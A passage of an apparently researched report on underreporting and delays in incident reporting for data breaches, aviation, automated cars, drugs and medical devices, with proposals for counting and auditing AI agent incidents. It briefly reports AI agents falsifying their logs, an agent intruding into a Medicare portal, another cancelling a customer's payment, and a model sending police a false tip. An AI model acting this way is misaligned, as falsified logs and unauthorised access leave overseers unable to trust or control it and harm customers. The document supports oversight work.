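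Subject to those doubts, the model predicts that the public would have known of 1,264 breaches in 2015 if every state had published its notices, required companies to tell credit agencies and dropped the exemption. The public actually knew of 781, so by this estimate about 38% went unreported to the public. The estimate excludes breaches that companies never detected or illegally concealed.

Undetected incidents are the hardest to measure. Retailers and other general businesses had the fewest known breaches per company. Medical organisations had about nine times as many and educational institutions 12 times as many. Hackers may find retailers less attractive, but accidental disclosures, such as an email to the wrong person, also made up an unusually small share of the breaches these businesses reported. Bisogni and colleagues suspect that many accidental disclosures went unnoticed or unreported.

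According to the dates in the letters, companies notified people an average of 102 days after a breach and 44 days after detecting it, so detection took roughly two months. When an insider stole the data, the time from breach to notice was about five times as long as for an accidental disclosure. These averages understate the delay across all breaches, because a breach that nobody detects produces no letter.

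The number of reports companies file can depend heavily on who will see them. In the first quarter of 2017, the data protection authority in the Netherlands, a country of 17 million people, received 2,300 breach reports, more than the model's estimate for the entire United States in a year. Bisogni and colleagues see this as over-reporting by cautious companies, which risk little because the authority doesn't publish the notices. The figure may also indicate how many small breaches never come to light under American laws.

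### Near misses that the FAA had lost

Underreporting can also happen after someone has filed a report. In 1981, US air traffic controllers went on strike and the government dismissed three quarters of them. The FAA then repeatedly cited a falling number of near midair collisions as evidence that flying was as safe as before. A consumer group, the Aviation Consumer Action Project, doubted this and used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the original reports from FAA field offices.

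The group examined three of the agency's nine regions and found many near collisions that were missing from the national database, as Moore recounts. The FAA then did its own recount:

| Year | Original count | Revised count | Share missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 | 286 | 475 | 40% |
| 1984 | 299 | 589 | 49% |

The original figures showed a 5% rise between the two years, and the revised figures showed a 24% rise. Because of the missing reports, the original figures left out much of the total and most of the increase.

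Pilots had reported the near collisions, but the FAA entered one in its database only after an inspector had investigated it. Inspectors never investigated some of the reports, and others never reached headquarters. From January 1985, field offices had to forward every preliminary report as soon as possible, headquarters staff logged it on arrival, and inspectors had 90 days to investigate.

This adds a stage to the earlier calculation of detection, recognition and filing, because the recipient must also record the reports it receives. If pilots had reported half of all near collisions in 1984, the database would have contained only about a quarter of them. The recount can't show what share pilots actually reported, because it compared the database with reports already filed.

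The consumer group could find the error only because the law gave it access to the original reports. California, New York and Illinois exempt AI incident reports from public-records requests, so an outside group could not make the same comparison there. Those states could keep the reports secret and still let an independent auditor check them against the published totals.

### Crashes that a car can detect

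The closest existing reporting duty for machines that act in the world and record what they do applies to cars with automated driving. In June 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes. The order covers both driverless cars and driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake while a person supervises. A crash can be reportable if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, so a company isn't exempt just because the software handed back control at the last moment. In June 2025 NHTSA extended the deadline for reporting the most serious crashes from one day to five and stopped requiring reports of some minor ones.

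A manufacturer can report only the crashes it knows about, and what it knows depends largely on whether its cars send it data. In NHTSA's first figures, released in June 2022, Tesla accounted for 273 of 392 crashes involving driver assistance. Tesla had many cars with driver assistance on the road, but its cars also transmitted crash data automatically, while some competitors had to wait for a customer to complain. NHTSA warned readers not to use the totals to compare companies.

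Even Tesla's data were incomplete. When NHTSA closed an investigation of the company's Autopilot system in April 2024, it noted that Tesla mostly received data on crashes that had set off an airbag or a similar device. Police records provide a rough independent count, and airbags deploy in only about 18% of the crashes they include. Tesla therefore probably received no data on most of the less violent crashes.

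Good sensors don't guarantee an honest report. In October 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. The car stopped, then pulled over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise reported the collision to NHTSA but left out the dragging, and in 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. A simple count would have included this crash among those reported, although the report lacked the detail that other developers of driverless cars most needed.

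A company that keeps detailed logs of its AI agents and reads them will discover more incidents than one that doesn't, so it will look more dangerous in public rankings based on incident counts. If regulators or customers treat a high count as proof of an unsafe product, they will discourage companies from looking for incidents.

### What AI incident databases can count

The two best-known sources of AI incident counts, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's news monitor, are useful for finding examples of harm, but they omit incidents that no one has made public. The database groups news articles and other public accounts of an event into a single entry.

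The false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police passed through all four of Bisogni and colleagues' layers. At first nobody had detected it, then only Anthropic knew, then the police, and finally the public. A database built on published accounts could not have included the tip until 83 days after the event, and would never have included it if Anthropic and the police had stayed silent.

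Large events are also more likely to be publicised. Bisogni and colleagues found that in states where neither the attorney general nor credit agencies received notices, the median publicly known breach involved 2,929 records. News of a breach in those states probably had to come from customers, and a breach with more victims is more likely to include someone who calls a journalist. In the letters that New Hampshire and Maryland published, by contrast, the median breach affected six residents. If agents mostly harm one customer at a time, as with the cancelled care-home payment, databases built from press reports will miss nearly all of the harm.

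Comparing the two AI databases with each other would not solve the problem, although statisticians can sometimes estimate a total from two incomplete lists. Suppose one list has 100 incidents, the other has 80, and 40 appear on both. The second list contains 40% of the incidents on the first, so if it contains 40% of all incidents, the total is 80 ÷ 0.4 = 200.

This method works only if being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. Two databases compiled from the same newspapers will overlap heavily. If they shared 70 incidents instead of 40, the estimate would drop to about 114, and both lists would look nearly complete. The method needs lists from different kinds of sources, such as news stories and customers' refund claims.

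### Counting from agents' logs

Logs could provide the missing count, much as diagnosis codes did in Switzerland. Suppose the budgeting app's agent carries out a million tasks in a month. A program flags the 2,000 in which the agent changed a payment above €200 without a recorded approval. An auditor reads a random sample of 500 flagged tasks and finds 100 real incidents, which implies about 400 among all 2,000.

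The auditor also has to check tasks that the program did not flag, or the count will include only the kinds of failure somebody anticipated. She reads a random 5,000 of the remaining 998,000 and finds one incident. That implies about 200 incidents among the unflagged tasks, for a total of about 600. If the company reported 60 incidents that month, about 90% went unreported.

Because the estimate of 200 rests on a single incident, the true number could easily be as low as five or as high as 1,100, which would put underreporting anywhere between 85% and 96%. Even so, the auditor could say with some confidence that most incidents were missing from the reports. At the Swiss reviewers' pace of one minute per record, reading all 5,500 logs would take about 92 hours, though the log of a long agent task would take longer to check than a hospital discharge summary.

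The company must not choose which logs the auditor sees, as OpenAI did at first when METR investigated its agents. A regulator could require companies to keep every log for a fixed period and let the auditor draw the sample. It would also need privacy rules, because the budgeting agent's logs contain customers' emails and bank details.

Logs can also be wrong. METR found that agents sometimes falsify them, so an auditor should compare a sample of them with records the agent can't alter, such as bank records.

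Some harmful actions look like successes in any log. If the care-home payment had been €150, the agent would have needed no approval, and the log would show that it had cancelled a standing order as requested. Only the customer knows that she wanted to keep it. To count cases like hers, the auditor would have to look at complaints and reversed payments, or ask a random sample of customers whether the agent had done anything they didn't want.

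## Surveys and randomised trials on why people do not report

Someone who notices an incident still has to recognise that it is reportable and take the trouble to report it. In surveys, health professionals who explain why they don't report drug reactions mostly cite a lack of knowledge or time, and roughly half as many mention a fear of lawsuits. In randomised trials, an hour of teaching increased reporting several times over, but the effect faded within about a year. Nobody seems to have run a comparable trial of confidentiality or immunity, which designers of AI reporting schemes disagree about.

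### The reasons health professionals give

*Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 65 studies from 36 countries, nearly all of them surveys, with samples of 80 to 3,351 people. The table gives the share of studies in which each reason for not reporting came up and the average share of respondents who gave it.

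| Reason for not reporting | Studies | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Not knowing what, how or where to report | 86.2% | 37.8% |
| Lack of time, energy or interest | 84.6% | 33.3% |
| Belief that drugs on sale are safe, or that their serious harms are already known | 46.2% | 28.6% |
| Reluctance to report a mere suspicion | 44.6% | 26.9% |
| Belief that nobody can be sure the drug was the cause | 33.8% | 34.4% |
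| No form available | 33.8% | 37.4% |
| Fear of a lawsuit | 29.2% | 19.5% |
| Belief that one case adds nothing | 27.7% | 23.5% |
| No payment for reporting | 21.5% | 22.2% |
| No feedback on earlier reports | 9.2% | 29.4% |
| Worries about confidentiality | 9.2% | 13.4% |

Fear of a lawsuit ranks well below ignorance and effort in both columns. But the share of studies that mention a reason depends partly on what researchers thought to ask. Only six studies mentioned a lack of feedback, yet a larger share of their respondents blamed it than blamed legal fears in other studies. In interviews with Ugandan health workers for *Understanding causes of incomplete reports of adverse drug reactions*, lack of feedback was probably the most important deterrent. One worker sent in several reports of lost libido among patients taking a new HIV drug, saw nothing come of them, and stopped reporting.

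Legal fears came up in 29 of the 45 studies in the same team's 2009 review, a much larger share than in the new one. The difference doesn't necessarily mean that clinicians have become less afraid, because the earlier review concentrated on Europe, while about two thirds of the newer studies come from Asia and Africa.

Pharmacists who run a shop have a business to protect as well as a professional duty, which makes them a little more like an AI company. In *Adverse drug reaction reporting by community pharmacists in the Greater Accra Region*, a survey of 210 Ghanaian pharmacists, 65.7% blamed underreporting on a lack of forms and 42.9% on workload. Fewer, but still about a quarter in each case, cited fear of legal consequences (24.8%) and fear of bad publicity for their pharmacy (24.3%).

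Survey respondents may also give reasons that are easier to admit, such as being busy rather than afraid. *Recognition and reporting of suspected adverse drug reactions by surveyed healthcare professionals* instead examined who had reported. Among 1,164 Ugandan professionals, 14% said they had filed a report in the past year. The odds of having reported were 1.7 times as high for those who knew whom to report to, and half as high in for-profit facilities as in public ones. Some people may have learned whom to report to by reporting, so this doesn't prove that the knowledge came first.

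### Trials of teaching

If ignorance is the main obstacle, teaching people to report should help. Figueiras, Herdeiro and colleagues tested this in *An educational intervention to improve physician reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), a trial covering all the national health service doctors in northern Portugal. They divided the region into 15 areas and randomly chose four for teaching. Randomising whole areas made it less likely that doctors would pass on what they learned to colleagues in the control group.

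The four areas had 1,388 doctors, and the other eleven had 5,063. Between March and July 2004, the team offered doctors in the four areas a reminder card, a report form and a one-hour session tailored to gaps in knowledge that an earlier study had found.

Before the teaching, these doctors filed 7.6 reports per 1,000 doctors a year. The teaching added about 90. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the increase was roughly tenfold (95% confidence interval 3.8 to 27.5). The effect was strongest in the first four months and remained statistically significant for 12 months.

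The rates also give some idea of whether the added reports were worth having. The categories in the table overlap.

| Type of reaction | Share of reports before | Share of added reports |
|---|---|---|
| Serious | 57% | 33% |
| Unexpected | 21% | 31% |
| Drug very likely the cause | 71% | 72% |
| Involving a new drug | 49% | 47% |

The added reports were less often about serious reactions, but more often about ones that regulators didn't expect. The "before" column is rough, because at 7.6 per 1,000 the four areas would have filed only about ten reports a year. Still, the teaching doesn't seem to have produced many trivial reports.

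Herdeiro, Polónia and colleagues (2008), in *Improving the Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, ran the same experiment with 342 pharmacists in the teaching group and 1,091 in the control group. Reporting rose nearly sixfold, and reports of serious reactions rose nearly tenfold. The effect remained significant for eight months.

In 2007 researchers divided the four areas again, offering workshops in two and telephone interviews of three to eight minutes in the other two. *Strategies to increase the sensitivity of pharmacovigilance in Portugal* covers the pharmacists, with 103 in the workshop group, 261 in the telephone group and 1,103 controls. *Improving adverse drug event reporting by healthcare professionals* (Shalviri, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2024), the latest review from the medical evidence network Cochrane, concludes that the workshops seemed to work better than the calls. Fewer people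 agreed to take part by telephone. But the areas offered workshops or calls had already had the 2004 visits and the control areas had not, so the groups started from different reporting rates.

A Spanish trial, *Effect of An Educational Intervention to Improve Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting* (Lopez-Gonzalez, Herdeiro and colleagues, 2015), looked at how long such effects last. In the trial, 2,120 doctors received written material and a 25-minute group session, according to *Educational interventions in pharmacovigilance to improve the knowledge, attitude and the report*.

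Shalviri and colleagues combined the Spanish trial with four Portuguese ones and estimated that teaching triples reporting (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 5.9). They rate the certainty of this estimate as low, partly because the trials' results differ so much. The five trials had 21,655 participants in total, but this figure probably counts many doctors and pharmacists twice, because four of the trials took place in the same 15 areas.

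The review states that the effect lasted no longer than six months in almost all the studies. That is too pessimistic about the two trials from 2004, which reported significant effects at 12 and eight months, but the effect of a single lesson still wears off.

Teaching also takes a lot of doctors' time for each report it produces. The extra 90 reports per 1,000 doctors come to about 125 a year across the four areas. If 27% to 81% of the doctors attended, the range Shalviri and colleagues give for workshops, each extra report in the first year took three to nine hours of doctors' time. The Swiss team that searched hospital codes for unreported reactions needed about 12 minutes per report.

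*Increasing adverse drug reaction reporting* found the largest effect but had one of the weakest designs. Researchers randomly chose one of three medical centres to receive lectures, posters, online learning and reminders. The odds of reporting there were 74 times as high as at the other two, then gradually declined. Only one centre received the programme, so nobody can separate the programme's effect from anything else unusual about that centre.

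### Letters, payments and easier forms

Shalviri and colleagues also reanalysed studies of other ways to increase reporting. A figure of 2 in the table means twice as many reports as usual, and an interval that includes 1 is compatible with no effect.

| Change | Country | Control group | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters or emails about reporting | Sweden | Randomised | 1.28 | 0.42–3.91 |
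| Bonus of 1% of salary, with fines or teaching | China, Spain | None | 4.29 | 0.32–56.76 |
| Awards, leave and extra pay | Saudi Arabia | None | 6.99 | 3.43–10.54 |
| Questions about drug reactions on the discharge form | France | Randomised | 2.06 | 1.11–3.83 |
| Report forms in prescription pads, or links in patient records | Spain, Portugal | None | 1.95 | 1.33–2.85 |
| Redesigned web form for medication errors | United States | None | 1.80 | 1.15–2.80 |
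| Pharmacist looking for cases on the wards | Switzerland | Not randomised | 11.07 | 6.24–21.38 |

The Swedish trials collected only 242 reports, and the interval for the effect of letters and emails runs from less than half the usual number of reports to nearly four times as many. These results don't support the firm conclusion in *Educational Interventions Improve Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting*, a summary for family doctors by Chiang, Rode and Sarkar (2025), that letters and emails do not affect the number of reports.

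The studies of payments are even less conclusive, because they compare the same hospitals before and after with no control group. In China, hospitals combined the bonus with a fine twice as large for failing to report a reaction. New rules on antimicrobial drugs later added compulsory monitoring and reporting, but two years on, the number of reports was 1.02 times what the earlier trend predicted, with an interval from 0.24 to 4.32. Shalviri and colleagues worry that payments and fines could encourage false reports, but none of the 15 studies in their review counted these.

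The French trial offers the best evidence for easier forms. Doctors already had to fill in a standard form when a patient left hospital. The researchers added questions to it about when a reaction had occurred and how it had developed, so reporting became part of an existing task. The hospital teams switched methods after eight weeks, and some may have carried habits from one method into the other. The review therefore also rates this evidence as low-certainty.

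The American study is less rigorous but closer to an AI developer's position, because only it tested a way of getting staff to report errors in giving medicines, some of which would have been their own. After standard screens and drop-down menus replaced an older electronic form, reports rose by 80% within a year. The Swiss pharmacist's result is the most dramatic among the controlled studies, but the same person looked for the cases and recorded the outcome.

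*Effectiveness of the Med Safety mobile application* (Kiguba, Mwebaza and colleagues, 2022) sets out plans for a cluster-randomised trial of a reporting app in Uganda, which may provide better evidence on forms. *Enhancing adverse drug reaction reporting through a pharmacy-led multi-component intervention* (Alruwaili, Abu-Huwaij and Khaleel, 2026) describes a study at a Saudi hospital that introduced a form staff open with a QR code. The study also taught staff and involved the community, and it had no control group, so it can't isolate the benefit of the form.

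None of the review's comparisons isolates the effect of feedback, meaning telling reporters what happened after they reported. The case for feedback is based on what people say in surveys and interviews, even though it would be simple to randomise which reporters receive it.

### The missing experiment on confidentiality

None of the 15 studies varied anonymity, confidentiality or immunity either. Whether to protect reporters is the central choice in designing a reporting regime, but few randomised trials have tested it. The main evidence is still the before-and-after counts from aviation.

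Protection may matter more to AI developers than the surveys suggest. Only 13.4% of respondents raised confidentiality, but that figure comes from six studies and mixes concern for the patient's privacy with concern for the reporter's. Respondents were also mostly describing harm from someone else's product. A doctor who reports a rash after an antibiotic seldom accuses herself of anything, and the report takes her a few minutes. An AI developer that reports an intrusion by its own agent may be giving evidence for a lawsuit against itself. Fear of liability probably ranks much higher among developers' reasons for not reporting, and an hour of teaching won't remove it.

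A regulator could test whether protection from enforcement makes companies report more incidents. Suppose 200 companies that deploy agents join a voluntary scheme, and the regulator promises a random half of them that it will not use their reports in enforcement. The regulator could then audit a sample of every company's logs, compare the share of incidents that each group reported, and check whether the protected companies had become more careless.

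### What AI company staff have said

The engineer or support worker who first notices a problem at an AI company is in some ways more like a clinician than the company is. Even if she doesn't fear for her job, she may not know what counts as an incident, and reporting one is extra work.

There is little evidence on how AI company insiders behave. *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* draws on interviews by AIWI, a nonprofit that promotes protections for AI company employees. Many of the insiders interviewed did not know, understand or trust their company's internal channels. Clinicians also describe the first two problems. However, AIWI was campaigning for companies to publish their policies, and people who agree to such interviews may be unusually worried.

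AIWI has also worked with Coventry University on an anonymous survey about barriers to speaking up. It is open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and AIWI plans to publish a report. Because taking part is voluntary and respondents need not name their employer, the survey will be better at identifying obstacles than at measuring how common they are.

In *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, four companies said they protect employees who report in good faith without being certain of a violation. But employees also have to believe these promises. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, one AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign. Staff who heard about the letter might reasonably discount their own employer's policy.

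Nobody appears to have surveyed the companies that deploy other firms' agents, whose reasons for staying silent may matter as much as the developers'.

### Easier reporting for agent incidents

The French discharge form suggests adding questions about agents to records that people already complete. Before closing any complaint about a payment, the budgeting app's support desk could be required to record whether the agent made the change and whether the customer had approved it. The worker who took the woman's call about the care home would then have been less likely to file it as a billing problem.

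Software could fill in most of the rest from the agent's log, which already contains the time, the model's version, its instructions and the tool calls that led to the cancelled payment. Incident reports usually lack these details, and a support worker could not easily supply them. A person would still have to describe the harm, which isn't in the log. Automatic forms also make it easy to send many reports, so the recipient would need a way to group duplicates.

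Training would probably help support staff recognise agent incidents, but the Portuguese results suggest that a company would have to repeat it at least once a year. A prompt that appears whenever a complaint involves an agent's action doesn't depend on staff remembering their training, though they may learn to dismiss it without reading it.

Users also need a way to report incidents, but the trials give little guidance on how to build one. *Improving the spontaneous reporting of suspected adverse drug reactions* (Routledge and Bracchi, 2023), an overview of systematic reviews, found that almost all the studies were aimed at professionals rather than patients. Since most consumers complain to the business that sold them the product, the obvious place for a report button is inside the app, next to each action the agent has taken. A woman whose agent cancelled her standing order could press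 the button beside that action, and the app would attach the log. The company should later tell her whether it found the fault, so that she has a reason to report again. The app should also send a copy, without her bank details, to the model's developer or an outside body at the same time, because otherwise her report could stop at the company with the most to lose from it.

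## Studies of delay: from incident to shared lesson

More reports are useful only if somebody learns from them in time. An incident becomes a shared lesson in stages. Someone detects and reports it, an analyst recognises a pattern, a company or regulator issues a warning, and other people change what they do. Researchers have timed these stages most thoroughly for medicines, where the longest delays seem to come before the manufacturer hears about a reaction and after the report reaches the regulator.

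### How often companies meet the deadline

A drug company in the United States must tell the Food and Drug Administration about a serious and unexpected reaction within 15 days of hearing about it. *Are Big Drug Companies Too Slow to Report Patient Deaths* (Andrews, 2015) describes a study by Paul Ma, Iván Marinovic and Pinar Karaca-Mandic of more than 1.6 million such reports from 2004 to 2014. About 90% arrived on time. Of the other 160,000, almost 40,000 took more than six months.

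Drug companies were late with about 12% of reports involving a death, compared with 9% of the rest. The researchers thought companies might be spending extra time verifying deaths, according to Medical Xpress' *Some adverse drug events not reported by manufacturers to FDA* (2015). But the FDA doesn't ask companies to check a report's accuracy or decide whether the drug was to blame. The true delays are probably longer, because the study relied on dates the companies supplied. In warning letters, the FDA has accused companies of misstating when they received a report and of classing serious reactions as minor, which removes the deadline.

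Medical device manufacturers have 30 days to report an adverse event to the FDA. Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025), in *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, analysed 4.4 million reports that the FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* says that over 1.2 million missed the deadline, but more than half of those had a missing or invalid date, so nobody can tell whether they were late. Among reports with usable dates, 16% were late, and two thirds of the late ones took more than six months. The share of late reports was 22.4% for the riskiest class of device and 6.9% for the safest. Reports of deaths were late less often than reports of malfunctions, the reverse of what one would expect from the drug study.

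Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports, which tended to arrive in large batches. Alexander Everhart, the lead researcher, suspected that manufacturers were holding back information, according to AHCJ's *Medical device manufacturers often delay reporting adverse safety events, study says* (2025). Becton Dickinson, which makes infusion pumps, said instead that its late reports came from a search of two million service records going back to 2018, which it carried out after an inspection in March 2020.

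If that is right, some of the longest delays come to light because a company finally searched its old records. OpenAI found its agent's intrusion into the Medicare portal through a similar search. A rule that punished every late report equally would discourage such searches, so officials need to know when the company found the event as well as when it happened. Everhart proposes making the discovery date compulsory on the FDA's form.

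Companies also risked little by reporting late. In 2015 Rita Redberg, the editor of the journal that published the drug study, said that companies had faced no disciplinary action for missing the deadline, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Drug manufacturers delay reporting serious adverse events*. Device reporting may have worsened since then. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes a new study that found an undercount of at least 12,000 adverse events, after the FDA allowed some companies to send "incomplete, inaccurate, and delayed" information.

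### From single reports to a pattern

One report of liver failure after an antibiotic proves little, because people also get liver failure for other reasons. Analysts therefore compare proportions. If 4% of reports about the antibiotic mention liver failure, compared with 1% of reports about other drugs, the ratio is 4. By one common rule, a safety signal exists when the ratio is above 2, there are at least three cases, and a statistical test suggests that chance is an unlikely explanation.

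*Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hashiguchi, Imai and colleagues, 2015) applied this rule and two similar ones to six reactions in the FDA's data. Three of the reactions were already on the label when the drug went on sale, and their signals appeared within 2 to 10 months. The other three were new, and their signals took 18 to 44 months. The table covers the new reactions.

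| Drug and reaction | Median time from reaction to FDA report, before a warning | After a warning | Signal appeared, months after release | Signal if every report had taken 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telithromycin (antibiotic), liver injury | 328 days | 16 days | 18–23 | 9–11 |
| Varenicline (stop-smoking drug), suicidal behaviour | 173 days | 57 days | 19–24 | 7–12 |
| Exenatide (diabetes drug), pancreatitis | 238 days | 87 days | 33–44 | 0–5 |

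The last column simulates every report reaching the FDA 15 days after the patient fell ill. Signals would have appeared roughly a year earlier for the first two drugs and about three years earlier for exenatide. Perfect compliance with the law would not make reports arrive this quickly, because the legal 15 days begin only when the company hears about the reaction. Since companies forward most serious and unexpected reactions on time, much of the delay of 173 to 328 days probably occurred before any company knew of the reaction.

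Reports arrived much faster after the FDA issued a warning, perhaps because doctors who know about a possible reaction recognise it sooner. Part of the improvement may be an artefact, because the data for each drug end little more than a year after its first warning and may miss the slowest reports. The sample is also small and unusual, since the researchers picked reactions that had received wide media coverage and only 28 reports linked telithromycin to liver injury.

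The FDA warned about exenatide and pancreatitis in October 2007, before any of the three statistical rules would have produced a signal. Presumably somebody had noticed a pattern by reading the reports.

### From a pattern to action

Every quarter the FDA publishes a list of potential safety signals that it is still evaluating. *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (2022) follows 603 of them from 2008 to 2019 and reports that by December 2021 the FDA had resolved 93% of those that were at least three years old. The agency changed the drug's label in 77% of all resolved cases and took no action in 22%.

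The time it takes to resolve a signal varies a great deal. In the third quarter of 2021 the FDA listed a possible link between a group of diabetes drugs and a kidney inflammation, and manufacturers of two of the drugs had updated their labels by June 2022. A possible link between acetaminophen (paracetamol) and a build-up of acid in the blood appeared on the list for the last quarter of 2023. In March 2026, more than two years later, the FDA was still deciding whether to act.

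In 2007 Congress gave the FDA stronger powers to monitor drugs after approval and to demand new studies. *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) compared drugs approved before and after the change. Among drugs that drew a safety action within five years of approval, the median time to the first action fell from 3.1 years to 1.8. Across all 560 drugs, the estimated time to a first action was 60% shorter after the change. The interval ran from 85% shorter to 7% longer, so the difference was not statistically significant, but the law may well have helped.

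Some of the remaining delay comes from waiting for evidence. Hilzenrath (2026) reports in *The FDA requires follow-up studies for drugs and devices* that hundreds of follow-up studies the FDA required are behind schedule.

Withdrawing a drug takes the longest. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) measured the time from the first published report of a reaction to the first country's decision to withdraw the drug. For drugs launched after 1960, the median was three years, and a quarter took eight years or more. When harms were reported sooner after launch, withdrawal did not follow the first report any faster.

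The same team's earlier study, *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (2015), covers 95 drugs that killed patients. Of the 81 launched after 1950, 47% stayed on sale for more than two years after the first reported death. The delay between a first reported death and withdrawal had not consistently shortened in 60 years.

Both studies include only drugs that were eventually withdrawn, so the danger looks more obvious now than it did at the time. A regulator that withdrew a drug after every suspicious death would remove many good ones. In 2010 the FDA heavily restricted Avandia, a diabetes drug, because it suspected that the drug raised the risk of heart problems. It lifted the restrictions in 2013 after concluding that the drug did not.

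In other cases the company already had the evidence. *Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers when very serious adverse drug reactions* recounts how lawyers discovered in 2010 that a manufacturer's report from 1993 had described widespread scarring in mice given gadodiamide, a dye used in medical scans.

These studies stop at the regulator's decision, but a new label has no effect until a doctor reads it and prescribes differently. The faster reports after FDA warnings suggest that someone was paying attention, but they don't show that doctors prescribed less. The clearest improvements followed withdrawals. Onakpoya and colleagues note that asthma deaths fell markedly after fenoterol left the market in New Zealand, and that a muscle and blood disorder became much rarer after L-tryptophan, a supplement, came off sale in 1989.

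### Device reports that surgeons could not see

For almost 20 years, the FDA let device makers report some injuries and malfunctions outside its public database. KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices* describes how the scheme began in 2000, when about 15 staff were reading thousands of reports a month, many almost identical. Makers of devices with well-known problems could apply to send a spreadsheet every quarter, half-year or year instead of individual reports. Deaths still had to go into the public database.

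The scheme grew to cover about 100 kinds of device but became so obscure that even Robert Califf, the FDA's deputy commissioner and then commissioner between 2015 and 2017, had not heard of it. When a surgical stapler locked up during an operation, the surgeon Douglas Kwazneski searched the public database for similar failures and found none. He then surveyed leading surgeons, and more than two thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had. In 2016 manufacturers filed 84 public reports about staplers and nearly 10,000 hidden ones.

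Secrecy also distorted comparisons between companies. Medtronic used the exemption for its staplers, while Johnson & Johnson says it did not. A sales representative could make the company that had reported openly look worse by printing out the public reports.

After journalists exposed the scheme, the FDA ended it and in 2019 released the hidden records, which covered 5.7 million incidents (Lupkin, 2019). KFF Health News' *More Than Half Of Surgical Stapler Malfunctions Went To Hidden FDA Database* reports nearly 110,000 malfunctions or injuries involving staplers and staples from 2011 to 2018, with more than 56,000 of them in the hidden system. In October 2021 the FDA moved staplers used inside the body out of its lowest-risk class. New models now need a review before sale, according to RAPS, an association of regulatory specialists.

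In 2004, an FDA official called the number of stapler deaths a "reason for concern" in a medical journal. The agency tightened the rules about 17 years later, some two and a half years after the exposure. Faster filing would have made little difference, because the reports had reached a regulator with the power to act. Surgeons could have changed their own practice much earlier if they had seen the numbers.

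There is little sign that manufacturers needed secrecy to report candidly. After Medtronic stopped using the exemption in 2017, its public reports about staples rose from 1,000 in 2015 to 11,000 in 2018. Reporting was compulsory, and most of the reports seem to have become public. This is one company's experience with a product whose faults the FDA already knew about, so it is weak evidence of how companies would report an embarrassing new failure.

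The FDA could have protected confidential details and still published totals for each device. Similarly, Denmark's aviation authority kept reports secret but released statistics and analysis every year. California, New York and Illinois plan to produce anonymised yearly summaries of AI incidents. If these summaries don't identify the product, a company choosing an agent could learn as little from them as Kwazneski did from the public database.

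Totals need careful definitions too. Makers of pelvic mesh, an implant that supports the organs, could attach a spreadsheet of as many as 1,175 alleged injuries to a single public report, so anyone counting reports would have counted one injury. An AI developer could likewise file one report for a fault that affected thousands of customers.

### Why aviation can learn from two reports

A single aviation report can explain what caused the incident, which makes patterns easier to recognise than in reports of drug reactions. Two reports about the unsafe approach to Las Vegas were enough for NASA to alert the FAA, without any statistical comparison.

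The weak point is getting reports from the recipient to people who can act on them. NASA's analysts read each report within five working days, but NASA cannot order an airline or the FAA to change anything, so their speed is a poor guide to when pilots become safer. Denmark's authority could act on the reports it received, and started its campaign against runway incursions within about a year of the first reports under the 2001 law.

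Before TWA Flight 514 crashed in 1974, United Airlines had warned its own pilots after a near miss at the same place, but no system existed to share that warning with TWA's pilots. Even a 24-hour reporting deadline would not have helped them if the FAA still had no procedure for passing the information on.

Agent incidents may resemble the Las Vegas reports more than drug reactions. If a developer can tell from a log which instruction or tool call led to the harm, they can rerun the task to see whether the agent repeats the mistake, which researchers cannot do with a patient who reacted to a drug.

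### Learning from a competitor's breach

Publishing incidents might spread lessons without a regulator if companies react to each other's failures. Ashraf (2022) tested this with data breaches and found that after a breach at a peer, companies strengthened their internal controls, the checks that keep their records and systems reliable. The study accounts for changes within each company, so a company's own problems are less likely to explain the result.

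After the widely publicised breaches at the retailer Target and the credit agency Equifax, other companies changed their preferences for directors with IT skills, according to the thesis *Widely publicized events and the demand for director skills*. Its premise is that the breaches raised the risk other boards perceived but not their actual risk.

It is unclear what kind of lesson other firms learn from a breach. A breach at Target may prompt a rival to take security more seriously in general, even if the rival doesn't know how the thieves got in. To fix the same fault, the rival would need technical details that notification letters usually leave out. A small firm's failure might be more instructive than Target's or Equifax's, but other firms might never hear about it.

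The four systems lose time or information at different points:

| System | First report | Who can learn from it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drug reports | Within 15 days, about 90% on time | Regulators, doctors and the public | Years can pass before strong action |
| Hidden device summaries | Quarterly to yearly | FDA staff | Doctors received no warning |
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | Within 10 days to qualify for the waiver | The FAA, airlines and readers of published reports | NASA cannot require a change |
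| US breach notices | Often within 45 to 90 days | Customers, and everyone if the state publishes them | Little technical detail |

Publishing raw reports faster won't fix all of these delays. In March 2026 the FDA announced a database that publishes adverse event reports in real time instead of quarterly. This saves at most a few months in a process that often takes years. CIDRAP's *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS* also notes that it is unclear how the agency will check the reports' credibility.

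### Early notice, later findings

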